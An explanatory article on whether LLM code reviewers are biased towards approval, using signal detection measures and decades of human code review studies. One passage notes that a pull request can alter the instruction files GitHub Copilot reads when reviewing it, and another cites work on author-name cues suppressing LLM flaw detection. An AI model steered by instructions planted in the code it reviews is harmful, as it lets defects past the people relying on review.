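# Do LLM code reviewers approve too easily? The evidence compared with decades of human code review

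## What code review is and how a reviewer's leniency is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. Reviewers look for mistakes, ask for clearer code and, on most teams, decide whether to accept the change. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do much of this reading, often on code that another model wrote. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be careless, or may work with people who seldom write bad code, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that an LLM lets too much through.

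Code review began as the formal inspection, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976. A group with assigned roles went through code line by line in a long meeting. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists the stages as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and reports that the process took up to three percent of a project's effort. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that Johnson and Tjahjono later found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Most teams now practise modern code review, which Bacchelli and Bird define in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* as informal, tool-based and regular. Detection rates from formal inspections come from reviewers who had prepared and set time aside, so they may not apply to someone reviewing a queue of small changes between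 other tasks.

### One change from submission to merge

In a hypothetical example, a developer at an online shop wants the checkout page to load faster, so she keeps each customer's discount in memory instead of looking it up every time. She edits the code on a branch, a separate version where she can work without affecting anyone else, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her edits, with a title and a description. The diff, meaning the lines she added and removed, is forty lines long and covers two files. Her change introduces a bug because the code that ends a discount, in a third file she did not change, doesn't clear the copy in memory, so customers keep discounts that have expired.

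*How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) describes the usual review cycle on GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code. Reviewers comment and request changes, the author replies and adds new commits (saved batches of edits), and a reviewer then either approves and merges the pull request or closes it unmerged. Automated tests may run along the way. In this example, they pass because nobody wrote a test for expiry. Many repositories also have a merge gate, a rule that blocks the merge until the required approvals and checks are in place.

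In CodeFlow, the Microsoft review tool that Bacchelli and Bird studied, a colleague would see the list of changed files, the author's description, the diff, and the other reviewers' comments and status. None of these would show the third file. But reviewers also tried to run the changed code, sent emails, and went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. A colleague who had written the expiry code would probably think of it unprompted.

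The information an LLM reviewer receives depends on the software around the model. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) defines the input to a review as the commits, the diff and the metadata (title, description, author), considered against the existing code. Its simplest setup calls the model once on the diff, from which a model could only guess at the expiry problem. The reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) were agents, LLMs that search files and run commands over many steps. They received a working copy of the whole repository with its history, plus the title, description and diff. They mostly read, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5, executed code in 9.7% of its turns, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.9%.

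GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, also reads a team's instruction files from the branch under review, according to GitHub's documentation. A pull request can therefore change the instructions its own reviewer follows. Copilot cannot see replies to its comments, so a developer's reply can neither persuade it to drop an objection nor accidentally reveal a mistake to it.

Reviewers write comments, usually on particular lines, and sometimes give a verdict. GitHub offers "Comment", "Approve" and "Request changes". *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) explains that Gerrit, another review tool, has a scale from +2 to −2, on which +1 means that the reviewer agrees with the change but wants someone else to confirm it. Copilot leaves only a "Comment" by default. Since September 2026, each of its reviews has also included an assessment of whether the pull request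 is ready to approve. Administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the merge gate, but this setting is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

An LLM reviewer can therefore be lenient by not mentioning a defect or by approving the change outright. If a tool only comments, researchers have to decide which comments count as objections. Suppose the developer also named her in-memory store "tmp2". That is a maintainability defect, which makes code harder to understand or change but doesn't affect its behaviour. The expired discounts are a functional defect, which makes the program behave wrongly. A reviewer who comments on the name but misses the discounts has made a fair objection and still let the bug through.

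### Three meanings of approval bias

People use "approval bias" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

In its loosest sense, "lenient" describes a reviewer with a high approval rate. That rate means little unless we know the quality of the code. A reviewer who approves 95 of 100 pull requests may be right to do so, because 95 of them may be sound.

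Leniency can also refer to the reviewer's threshold, which is how much apparent evidence of a defect the reviewer needs before flagging a change. A reviewer of the checkout change might notice that nothing clears the stored discounts, assume that somebody handles it elsewhere, and approve. A reviewer who regularly settles doubts this way has a high threshold. Whether it is too high depends on the consequences of mistakes, and a team that handles payments should want a lower threshold than a team building a throwaway prototype.

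The last use is for leniency that a cue sets off, such as the author's name or a reassuring description. These cues are part of the framing, what a reviewer is told about a change as distinct from the code itself. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of LLMs that look for security flaws, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) in full, allows for effects in both directions: the label "long-time contributor" might suppress detection, while "first-time contributor" might raise it above a neutral baseline. A reviewer could thus have a sensible threshold on average and still wave through the work of favoured authors. (An author's record is real evidence about how likely a defect is, so some attention to it is reasonable. The trouble starts when a reviewer passes a defect that the same reviewer would have flagged under another name.)

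A reviewer is biased towards approval when the quality of the code does not justify the leniency, whether because the reviewer's threshold for objecting is too high or because the reviewer favours the name attached to the code. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of bias.

### The measures

Every reviewed change is either defective or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or approves it. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of defective changes that the reviewer flags. Defective changes that the reviewer approves are false approvals. Sound changes that the reviewer flags are false rejections, and the false rejection rate is their share of all sound changes. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are defective.

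A reviewer who flags everything catches every defect, so the detection rate alone cannot separate skill from strictness. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each. Psychologists first used it in perception experiments, such as testing whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a case similar to code review, in which factory quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, while their ability to see faults stays the same, so the remedy differs from the one for declining ability.

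The theory supposes that each change gives the reviewer some amount of apparent evidence of a defect. Sound changes give varying amounts, spread in a bell curve. Defective changes form a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The reviewer flags whatever falls above the threshold. Write H for the share of defective changes flagged and F for the share of sound changes flagged. Then:

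d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a position on the bell curve in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When d′ is 0, the reviewer cannot tell defective changes from sound ones. The second quantity, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a positive c wants more evidence before flagging a change, and so approves more.

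This sign convention treats flagging as the "yes" response. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to LLMs that accept or reject another model's work, using the convention given here.

Now take two invented reviewers. Reviewer A flags 60% of defective changes and 20% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about 0.29. Reviewer B flags 40% and 10%, for a d′ of about 1.03 and a c of about 0.77. They tell good code from bad almost equally well, and B simply needs more convincing. Give each of them the same 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective, and add a third "reviewer" who approves everything unread:

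| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes flagged | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Defective changes approved | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound changes flagged | 190 | 95 | 0 |
| Changes approved in all | 780 | 885 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 14% | 17% | none |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 87.5% | 95% |

The rubber stamp, who never looks at the code, has the highest accuracy (the share of correct decisions) of the three. If half the changes were defective, the order would reverse even though the reviewers had not changed, with A right 70% of the time, B 65% and the rubber stamp 50%. Reviewers with opposite habits can also have the same accuracy. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on when to call a software tool and found two with nearly identical balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of example), although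 one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

We also can't tell from the formulas whether A or B is the better reviewer. A catches ten more defects than B but also wrongly rejects 95 more changes. A is therefore better only if missing one defect does more harm than wrongly rejecting nine or ten changes.

The 5% in this example is also invented. Across the seven Apache Software Foundation projects in *KG-Commit* (2026), the share of commits labelled "bug-inducing" runs from 14% in Camel to 62% in Hive, and *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) reports a project with only 6.1%. Researchers commonly assign these labels by taking a later fix and finding who last changed the lines it repaired. Yang and colleagues call this method noisy, because the last person to change a line may only have tidied it. Even so, the spread is wide enough that precision on one project is a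 very poor guide to precision on another. Reviewer A's precision, 14% in the table, would be about 83% on a project where 62% of changes were defective.

People may also shift their threshold when defects are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect as a shift in threshold. The size of the effect could well differ for reading code, but an experiment in which half the changes are defective may overstate the share of defects that human reviewers catch in practice. An LLM that reviews each change in a fresh session has no earlier run of clean changes to shift its threshold, though its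 instructions might hint at how common defects are.

Both d′ and c, as calculated here, assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ changes with the threshold, and yes-or-no verdicts can't be used to check the widths. That requires graded answers, such as the confidence ratings discussed in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which also covers a version of the theory with unequal widths. The gap between 1.10 and 1.03 is therefore not a reliable basis for conclusions.

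Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged changes and 1 to the total, for both defective and sound changes. A reviewer who flags 10 out of 10 defective changes then gets a z(H) of about 1.7, and one who flags 100 out of 100 gets about 2.6.

The threshold measure also depends on the mix of examples in the test, a weakness that Dong and colleagues stress. If Reviewer A moves to a test with subtler defects and flags 40% of them, while still flagging 20% of the sound changes, A's c rises from 0.29 to 0.55, even though A demands as much evidence as before. Comparing c makes sense for two reviewers on the same changes, or for one reviewer on the same changes under two descriptions, but it can be badly misleading across benchmarks.

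### Which studies can measure what

Computing H requires knowing which changes are defective, as in experiments with known defects. Computing F requires sound changes, which many tests of LLM reviewers don't include. Each of the 1,000 open-source tasks that Yang and colleagues built contains a human-confirmed bug, so their results give a detection rate but no false rejection rate. Yang and colleagues count only a reviewer's top few findings, which limits the credit for indiscriminate complaints. Pereira and colleagues label one defect in each pull request and acknowledge that there may be others.

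Those unlabelled defects make precision hard to measure. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each document and scored every other finding as a false positive, including correct reports of errors that were already there. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision figure because a comment outside the answer key may still be valid. Using past human reviewers' comments as the key does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues object that such comments can be nitpicks and that they omit valid points the humans never raised. When the key is incomplete, measured precision tends to be too low. For the same reason, the label "sound" often means only that nobody has found a defect yet.

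This gap is worse in records of real reviews. They contain the approvals, comments and waiting times, but on the day of the merge they don't show which approved changes have bugs. Some misses are discovered later, when a user reports a fault and someone traces it back to the pull request that introduced it. Yang and colleagues gathered part of their collection this way. The expired discounts would be counted only if somebody at the shop noticed them, since customers have little reason to complain.

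## Experiments on how many defects human reviewers find

Real review records don't show every defect in the code, so experimenters can give people code with known defects instead. The task is artificial, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenters set it up.

### Code reading compared with testing

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared code reading with two kinds of testing. The 74 participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who wrote ground software for satellites and had an average of ten years' experience. The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling functions and a database of bibliographic references, each 145 to 365 lines long. Together they contained 34 faults, some left by the original programmers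 and some planted. Each participant worked on three programs, using a different method on each.

The code readers were given the source code, without comments, and a specification of what the program should do, and they never ran the program. They worked out what each small block did, combined these into an account of the whole program, and compared that account with the specification. Functional testers saw only the specification, chose inputs from it, and looked for wrong outputs. Structural testers read the source and wrote tests until every statement had run at least once. Only then did they receive the specification to check the outputs against.

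Across all participants, code readers found an average of 54% of a program's faults, functional testers about 55% and structural testers 41%. Professionals found 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading code than by the two kinds of testing, which puts professional readers at roughly 60%, even though most of them used functional testing in their jobs.

The methods also caught different kinds of fault. Readers found just under half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers found 31% and structural testers 25%. Functional testers found two thirds of the control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, while readers found 43%. Only one reader in six noticed a spelling mistake in an error message. So it can still help to have someone read a change that has passed its tests, but careful reading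 doesn't replace testing.

Across the three methods, individual reviewers found anywhere from none to all of a program's faults. The standard deviation among code readers was 29 percentage points. Chance explains some of that spread, because even if every reader had the same 54% chance of spotting each fault, the standard deviation for a program with nine faults would be about 17 points. Some programs were also harder than others. The rest could reflect large differences in skill or effort, but experience explains little of it. Years of professional experience had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of faults found, although the eight most senior professionals did find more than their colleagues.

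After each session, the professionals guessed what share of the faults they had found. Across all three methods, their guesses averaged 75%, but they had actually found 50%. Code readers' guesses correlated most strongly with their results (0.79), so readers who had found fewer faults tended to give lower guesses. A reviewer who overestimates this much could approve a program in good faith while half its faults remain.

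These conditions were generous in some respects. Participants spent an average of 3.3 hours per program and had a written specification, whereas the reviewer of a pull request often has only a title and a description. But the programs had no comments, which put the code readers at a disadvantage, as Basili and Selby point out. The experiment gives no false rejection rate because every program had faults and the measures don't include false reports.

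### Adding more reviewers

If one reader misses nearly half the faults, an obvious remedy is to add readers. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested this on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. They ran 88 inspections over 18 months, mostly drawing reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They randomly assigned one, two or four people to review each unit of code, which averaged about 300 lines. Some units went through two sessions with different reviewers, and for some of those the code's author had to repair the defects found in the first session before the second began.

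Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting a team of four into two pairs didn't help, and neither did having a pair work separately. Repairing defects between sessions didn't reliably help either, and for teams of two it raised the median wait for the inspection meeting from about 10 working days to 20, though only four inspections were done this way.

The comparison between one reviewer and two rests on small numbers, because the project dropped single-reviewer inspections after seven of them had gone badly. Their timing probably doesn't explain the poor results, since they took place early, when reviewers were generally finding more defects per line. The finding on teams of four is less secure. There were only 13 such inspections, compared with 26 that used two reviewers in a single session, so a modest benefit from two more reviewers could have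 gone undetected.

Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, which is odd given their individual reviews before the meetings. Reviewers first read the code alone and listed suspected defects. Their lists almost never overlapped (the median overlap was zero for both team sizes), and each member of a large team found about as many defects as each member of a small one. Four lists should therefore have held about twice as many defects as two. At the meetings, however, the teams of four rejected a larger share of the reported issues, and Porter and colleagues raise the possibility that some of these were real defects. If so, the larger teams discarded defects that a member had already found, a kind of leniency that experiments on people working alone cannot detect.

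The experiment doesn't yield a detection rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The inspections turned up a median of 12 defects per thousand lines. Porter and colleagues tried to estimate the total with a method biologists use to count animals, by marking those they catch and checking how many reappear in a second catch. If two reviewers find mostly the same defects, probably few remain undiscovered. The method failed because the reviewers often found no defects in common.

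The typical overlap of zero suggests that individual reviewers caught well under half the defects, unless they were looking for different kinds. If each reviewer had independently caught half, a third of the defects found by a pair, and nearly three quarters of those found by a team of four, would have been on more than one reviewer's list. This inference is rough because a typical unit yielded only three or four defects.

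Only 13% of the issues that individual reviewers wrote down while preparing turned out to be true defects. About half needed no change, and the rest concerned style and maintenance. These were experienced developers reviewing a commercial product, so the complaint that an LLM reviewer's comments are mostly noise can apply to human reviewers too.

### Security flaws

Reviewers can miss defects even when they look for only one kind. Researchers hired 30 developers to do a security review of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as we would expect if reviewers differ in how sure they must be before reporting a problem. Another possible explanation is that some of them spent longer and wrote more down.

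Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, looked at how far detection depends on recognising a familiar flaw. They recruited participants online and kept the results of 146, of whom 105 had at least three years' professional experience. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java to a system that manages employees' vacations. The instructions did not mention security.

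The experimenters randomly assigned reviewers one of two versions of the change. One version contained an SQL injection flaw. The program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter part of a command instead of an ID and the database would run it. In the other version, employees could buy extra vacation days, but the program did not check that the number was positive, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user entered, and the diff showed everything a reviewer needed to spot either one.

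Of the 80 reviewers given the version with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 given the version with the missing check on the number of vacation days, only 14 found the problem (21%). SQL injection is a textbook example, whereas reviewers had to imagine somebody entering a negative number to see the problem with the vacation days. Many reviewers seem to have recognised a pattern they had learned rather than asked more generally whether the input was safe. Both versions also had an ordinary bug, a mishandled corner case, which the two groups found at similar rates (49% and 56%), so the gap doesn't come from one group being less careful.

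After the first review, Braz and colleagues told all participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked the 80 who had missed it to look again. Twenty of them then found it. The warning and the second look together raised the share of participants who had found the vulnerability from 45% to 59%.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the warning, because everyone received it and no group took a second look without one. All the changes contained a vulnerability, so we also can't tell how many people would have "found" one in sound code after the same warning. The warning may simply have lowered their threshold for reporting one. The 60 are also hard to interpret, because people who believed they had already found the flaw could skip the second look, and some of them may have been wrong.

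Still, telling reviewers that about 140 lines of code definitely contained a vulnerability is a stronger hint than any team could give in practice, and 41% of participants never found it. A general reminder to think about security would probably help less.

### The order of files and instructions for reading

A pull request often changes both production code, which users run, and test code, which checks that the production code works correctly. Some developers recommend reading the tests first, since they show what the change is supposed to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tested this approach with 92 developers, 77 of whom had at least two years of professional experience. The developers completed more than 150 reviews online.

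The changes came from JPacman, a small open-source Java project that the experimenters chose because participants would not know it. One change contained four bugs and two maintainability defects, and the other contained five bugs and three maintainability defects. Most of the bugs were planted. Participants saw the tests first, the production code first, or the production code alone. They could switch freely between tests and production code and had no time limit.

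| | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability defects found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability defects found in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |
| Average review time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Reading the tests first did not help reviewers find more bugs in the production code, although that was the hope behind the practice. The differences in the first row are small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers who began with the tests found more than twice as many bugs in the tests, but fewer maintainability defects in the production code. Review times did not differ significantly. The simplest explanation is that reviewers had a roughly fixed amount of attention and gave more of it to whatever they read first.

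Developers often review files in the order their software shows them. In a separate survey of 103 developers, Spadini and colleagues found that 35% of those who don't start with the tests were following their review tool's order, which is usually alphabetical. One respondent preferred to get the production code out of the way early because "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get". A team could put the riskiest files first with almost no effort, but reviewers would probably miss more in the files at the end.

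Whether reviewers found a bug in the tests depended more on which of the two changes they reviewed than on the order of the files. After adjusting for experience, time spent and other factors, the odds of finding a given bug in the tests were a little over three times as high when the tests came first, and about seven times as high on one change as on the other. An experiment using only one of these changes would have produced a very different detection rate.

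Reviewers can also follow explicit instructions. Checklists have worked well in formal inspections, and some researchers have also given each inspector a scenario, which gives specific directions about what to look for. Spadini and colleagues recount that Porter and Votta found scenarios helped people inspect requirements documents, and that two later sets of experiments confirmed this. Two others contradicted it, and nobody has explained why. Requirements describe what a program should do, so it isn't clear how far even the favourable results apply to someone reading a diff.

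The experiments on code don't establish how much a reading technique helps reviewers find defects. The Lucent reviewers had no checklists. Changing the size and number of teams had brought little improvement, so Porter and colleagues concluded that real improvement would have to come from better techniques for detecting defects. The code readers in the NASA experiment followed a strict technique, building up an account of the program block by block, and the professionals among them did well. But Basili and Selby had no group that read the code without instructions, so we can't tell how much the technique contributed.

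### Why there is no single human baseline

Average detection rates for functional defects in these experiments range from 17%, for bugs in tests that reviewers saw second, to 65%, for SQL injection. Most of the other averages lie between about 20% and 60%. An LLM reviewer can therefore look better or worse than people depending on which average it is compared with.

Time may explain part of the difference. The participants who found about half the faults in the 1980s had hours for each program, and the inspections at Lucent took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines. The JPacman reviewers found about 30% of production bugs in six or seven minutes. The code and the defects were different too, so nobody can attribute the gap to time alone. But quoting 54% as the share of defects a human reviewer catches assumes that the reviewer has several hours and a specification.

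Another difficulty is that these figures are shares of known defects, while a team cares about whether a bad change gets through. A reviewer needs to notice only one bug to send a change back. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting any given bug, independent of the others. If a change contains five bugs, the reviewer will miss them all and wrongly approve it 17% of the time. With a single bug, the false approval rate rises to 70%. Spadini and colleagues deliberately put in more bugs than real code would have, because with fewer they would have needed many more participants.

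Even the 70% figure would hold at work only if reviewers objected to every bug they noticed. The experimenters scored what people reported, not whether they would have approved the change. At work, a reviewer with a high threshold for objecting might notice a bug and say nothing.

The rates are probably too high for everyday review, for several reasons. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and the JPacman reviewers had a constant on-screen reminder to look for bugs and maintainability defects. Every change was defective, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, at least in visual search. The two online experiments also excluded people who hardly tried. Braz and colleagues kept only participants who had made at least one comment, and Spadini and colleagues required either a comment or more than five minutes of reviewing. This is a sensible way to remove people who clicked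 through without reading, but it also removes reviewers who approve a change after a brief glance and no comment, and a study of leniency needs to count them.

Other conditions probably made the rates too low. The online experiments used code that participants had never seen before, so that nobody would have an advantage. A colleague who has worked on a system for years knows which parts are fragile and which assumptions other files depend on. The experimenters also chose or wrote self-contained changes, which excluded bugs like the one in the checkout example, where a file outside the diff fails to clear an expired discount. We can't tell from these results how well a knowledgeable colleague would do on such bugs, or how much worse a stranger would do.

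Three of the four experiments also lacked accountability and deadlines, which could make reviewers either more careful or quicker to approve. The online participants were anonymous volunteers, and Braz and colleagues gave five dollars to charity for each one who finished. None of them would have to fix the program if it broke, which might make them less careful than a colleague who would. But they also had no work of their own waiting and no relationship with the author to protect, either of which might make a colleague approve more quickly. The Lucent experiment was the only one in which people reviewed code that their own organisation was going to use, under real deadlines, but it could not measure a detection rate.

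## What company and open-source records show about human review

Records from companies and open-source projects cover ordinary work. Unlike most reviewers in the experiments, these reviewers usually knew the system and had to work with the code they approved. The records don't include a list of known defects, so researchers have to estimate the total or measure something else.

### Early figures from IBM and Cisco

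In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan judged inspections by their "error detection efficiency", the share of the errors present before inspection that the inspections found. He estimated the total by adding the errors people found later, in testing and in use, to those found by inspection.

One of Fagan's cases was a 4,439-statement program at Aetna, an American insurer. Teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Another 8 per thousand turned up before acceptance testing, and none in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. Fagan reported that the inspections found 82% of the errors. In a second case, a systems-programming project, they found about two thirds.

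Both figures are higher than the 54% that code readers averaged in Basili and Selby's experiment, but they probably overstate how well inspections work. Each combines a design inspection with a code inspection, and Fagan notes that in the second case neither would have reached two thirds alone. The total also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Fagan's definition of an error covers faults that make a program malfunction or miss its specification, but his sample list from one code inspection includes a comment that needed expanding and a redundant check. Testing would rarely find either, so counting them raises the inspections' share.

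Fagan also suggested preparing for systems code inspections at about 125 lines an hour and inspecting at about 150, in sessions of no more than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. The Aetna teams went roughly four to six times as fast and still had the higher detection figure. The programs were too different for this comparison to show that speed is harmless, but a speed limit based on one kind of code may not suit another.

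The review speed limits that developers now quote mostly come from a study that SmartBear, which sells code review software, conducted with Cisco, a customer. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing system, and SmartBear's software logged the lines of code, the hours spent and the defects found. SmartBear's summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines.

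SmartBear measured effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, so the company advised reviewing 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. It also advised going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The blogger Conley quotes SmartBear's finding that density was below average in 87% of cases above 450 lines an hour. Together, the two limits imply a maximum session of about an hour, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

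These data only weakly support the advice, though the advice is sensible. SmartBear did not assign people to review at different speeds. Writing up a defect, and perhaps discussing it, takes time, while a reviewer reading clean code can move quickly. Slow reviews would therefore have more reported defects even if slowing down didn't help anyone find them. Comparing defect density across change sizes has a similar problem. A 2,000-line change may be mostly a repeated renaming, with few defects per line to find, while a single defect in a ten-line change already gives a density of 100 per thousand lines.

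Defect density also leaves out the defects that reviewers missed. The advice has circulated alongside a claim that reviews within these limits find 70% to 90% of defects, but a count of defects found can't support that claim without an estimate of how many were missed.

In about 15% of reviews at Cisco, the author had annotated the change with explanations before the reviewers saw it, and those reviewers found hardly any defects. SmartBear thought that authors might have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes might have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said. After reading 300 of these reviews, it decided in favour of the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the code.

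That is good evidence that the reviewers were still thinking, but it doesn't show that they found as many of the remaining defects as they would have without the annotations. Testing that would require giving the same defective code to some reviewers with annotations and to others without them.

### What reviewers object to

Defect counts like Cisco's give little information about what kinds of defects reviewers find. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software, and 371 from 23 reviews by students. The company kept no detailed records, so Mäntylä attended and recorded its review meetings. He and Lassenius counted as a defect anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality.

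About 75% of these findings were maintainability defects, which don't affect the program's visible behaviour. With false alarms excluded, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. Many were more than matters of taste. At the company, 55% concerned the code's structure, such as misplaced functionality or branches that could never run. About a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and only about a tenth concerned layout.

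The programmers who wrote the code had already tested it, at least briefly, which would have removed some functional defects before review. *Software Evolvability* (Mäntylä, 2009) therefore describes the three-to-one ratio as a result for reviews that follow light functional testing. Reviewers of untested code would probably find a larger share of functional defects.

A comment in a meeting doesn't always lead to a better program, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, looked at what authors changed between submitting code and getting it accepted. They wanted projects that reviewed every change. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to do some kind of review, only two qualified. These were ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. Beller and colleagues took two samples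 of tasks from ConQAT and one from GROMACS, and classified over 1,400 changes by hand:

| | ConQAT, random sample | ConQAT, most recent tasks | GROMACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 89 | 60 |
| Changes made during review | 892 | 361 | 216 |
| Share affecting only maintainability | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Median changes per task | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Review comments that led to a change | 93% | 91% | 65% |

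The split between maintainability and functional changes is again close to 75:25, in projects with different languages, people and review processes. Beller and colleagues adapted their categories from Mäntylä and Lassenius, so the two studies separated these changes in much the same way. That makes the comparison fair, but any quirk in the categories would affect both studies.

Between 10% and 22% of the changes were not made in response to a written comment. The ConQAT developers explained that nearly all of these were improvements the author thought of during the review. They occurred only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something, so one objection may prompt an author to look again at the rest of the code. If so, counting only what reviewers point out would understate the benefit of review.

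Developers expect code review to focus on bugs more than it does. When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed Microsoft employees, 44% of the 873 programmers and 44% of the 165 managers ranked finding defects as the main reason for reviewing code. But of 570 review comments, only 78 (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements to code that already worked. Most of the defect comments were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security.

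The 14% may somewhat understate bugs' share of the problems reviewers raised. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which leaves out any bug that a reviewer pointed out and the author fixed without replying. They also counted comments rather than problems, so a long argument about design counts more than a short exchange about a bug.

Interviews at Microsoft suggested a less flattering reason for the gap. Some developers said that reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy, and one senior developer had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems. Reviewers also said that finding defects required a deeper understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. A reviewer can comment on variable names without understanding the change, so a long list of comments is poor evidence that anyone has checked whether the code works.

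Software could do some of this work without a language model. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe, in *Concerns identified in code review*, classified 417 concerns that reviewers had raised in seven open-source Java projects. Five existing static analysis tools, which check code against fixed rules without running it, could have caught 22% of them. Accurate rules would have been easy to write for another 16%. An LLM reviewer that matches people on such concerns may save them time, but it isn't necessarily any better at finding bugs.

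### Whether reviews find bugs

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft, reports that about 15% of reviewers' comments at the company pointed to a possible defect and at least half were about maintainability. The text is milder than the title, saying only that reviews "often do not find functionality issues that should block a code submission".

Taken literally, the title's claim that code reviews do not find bugs is wrong. About a fifth of the defects Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded at the engineering company were functional, or roughly 80 in nine reviews. Those reviews covered large changes, some of them thousands of lines long. In the open-source projects, the percentages in the table imply more than 300 functional changes across 249 tasks. Not all of these changes repaired a bug, and a few large tasks account for many of them, but it is very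 unlikely that reviewers would have prompted so many without finding any bugs.

We also can't infer from the 15% what share of bugs reviewers catch. Suppose a change contains two bugs and twenty badly chosen names. A reviewer who comments on both bugs and eighteen of the names has caught every bug, yet only 10% of the comments are about bugs. If another reviewer finds one bug and nothing else, all of that reviewer's comments are about bugs, but half the bugs get through. The mix of comments depends on how many problems of each kind the code contains and which ones the reviewer chooses to mention.

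The milder claim, that most reviews turn up nothing serious enough to stop a merge, is much more plausible. It fits the small logic errors that Bacchelli and Bird found, and the many open-source tasks that passed without any change. Review comments alone can't show whether this is because reviewers miss serious problems or because most changes don't have any.

People often reply to Czerwonka and colleagues that code review is not only for finding bugs. At Microsoft, 39% of programmers gave improving the code as their main reason for reviewing. Others wanted to spread knowledge of the system, keep the team informed or find a better solution. Czerwonka and colleagues accept that review has these uses, but they wanted teams to be more selective about where to apply it because of the time it takes. Developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing, and the median change waited about 24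 hours for all its approvals.

Maintainability also has measurable value. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues that used two versions of a system with the same functions but different structures. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the worse-structured version and 36% longer to fix errors in it. A project that expects to keep its code for ten years could reasonably pay for review for this reason alone.

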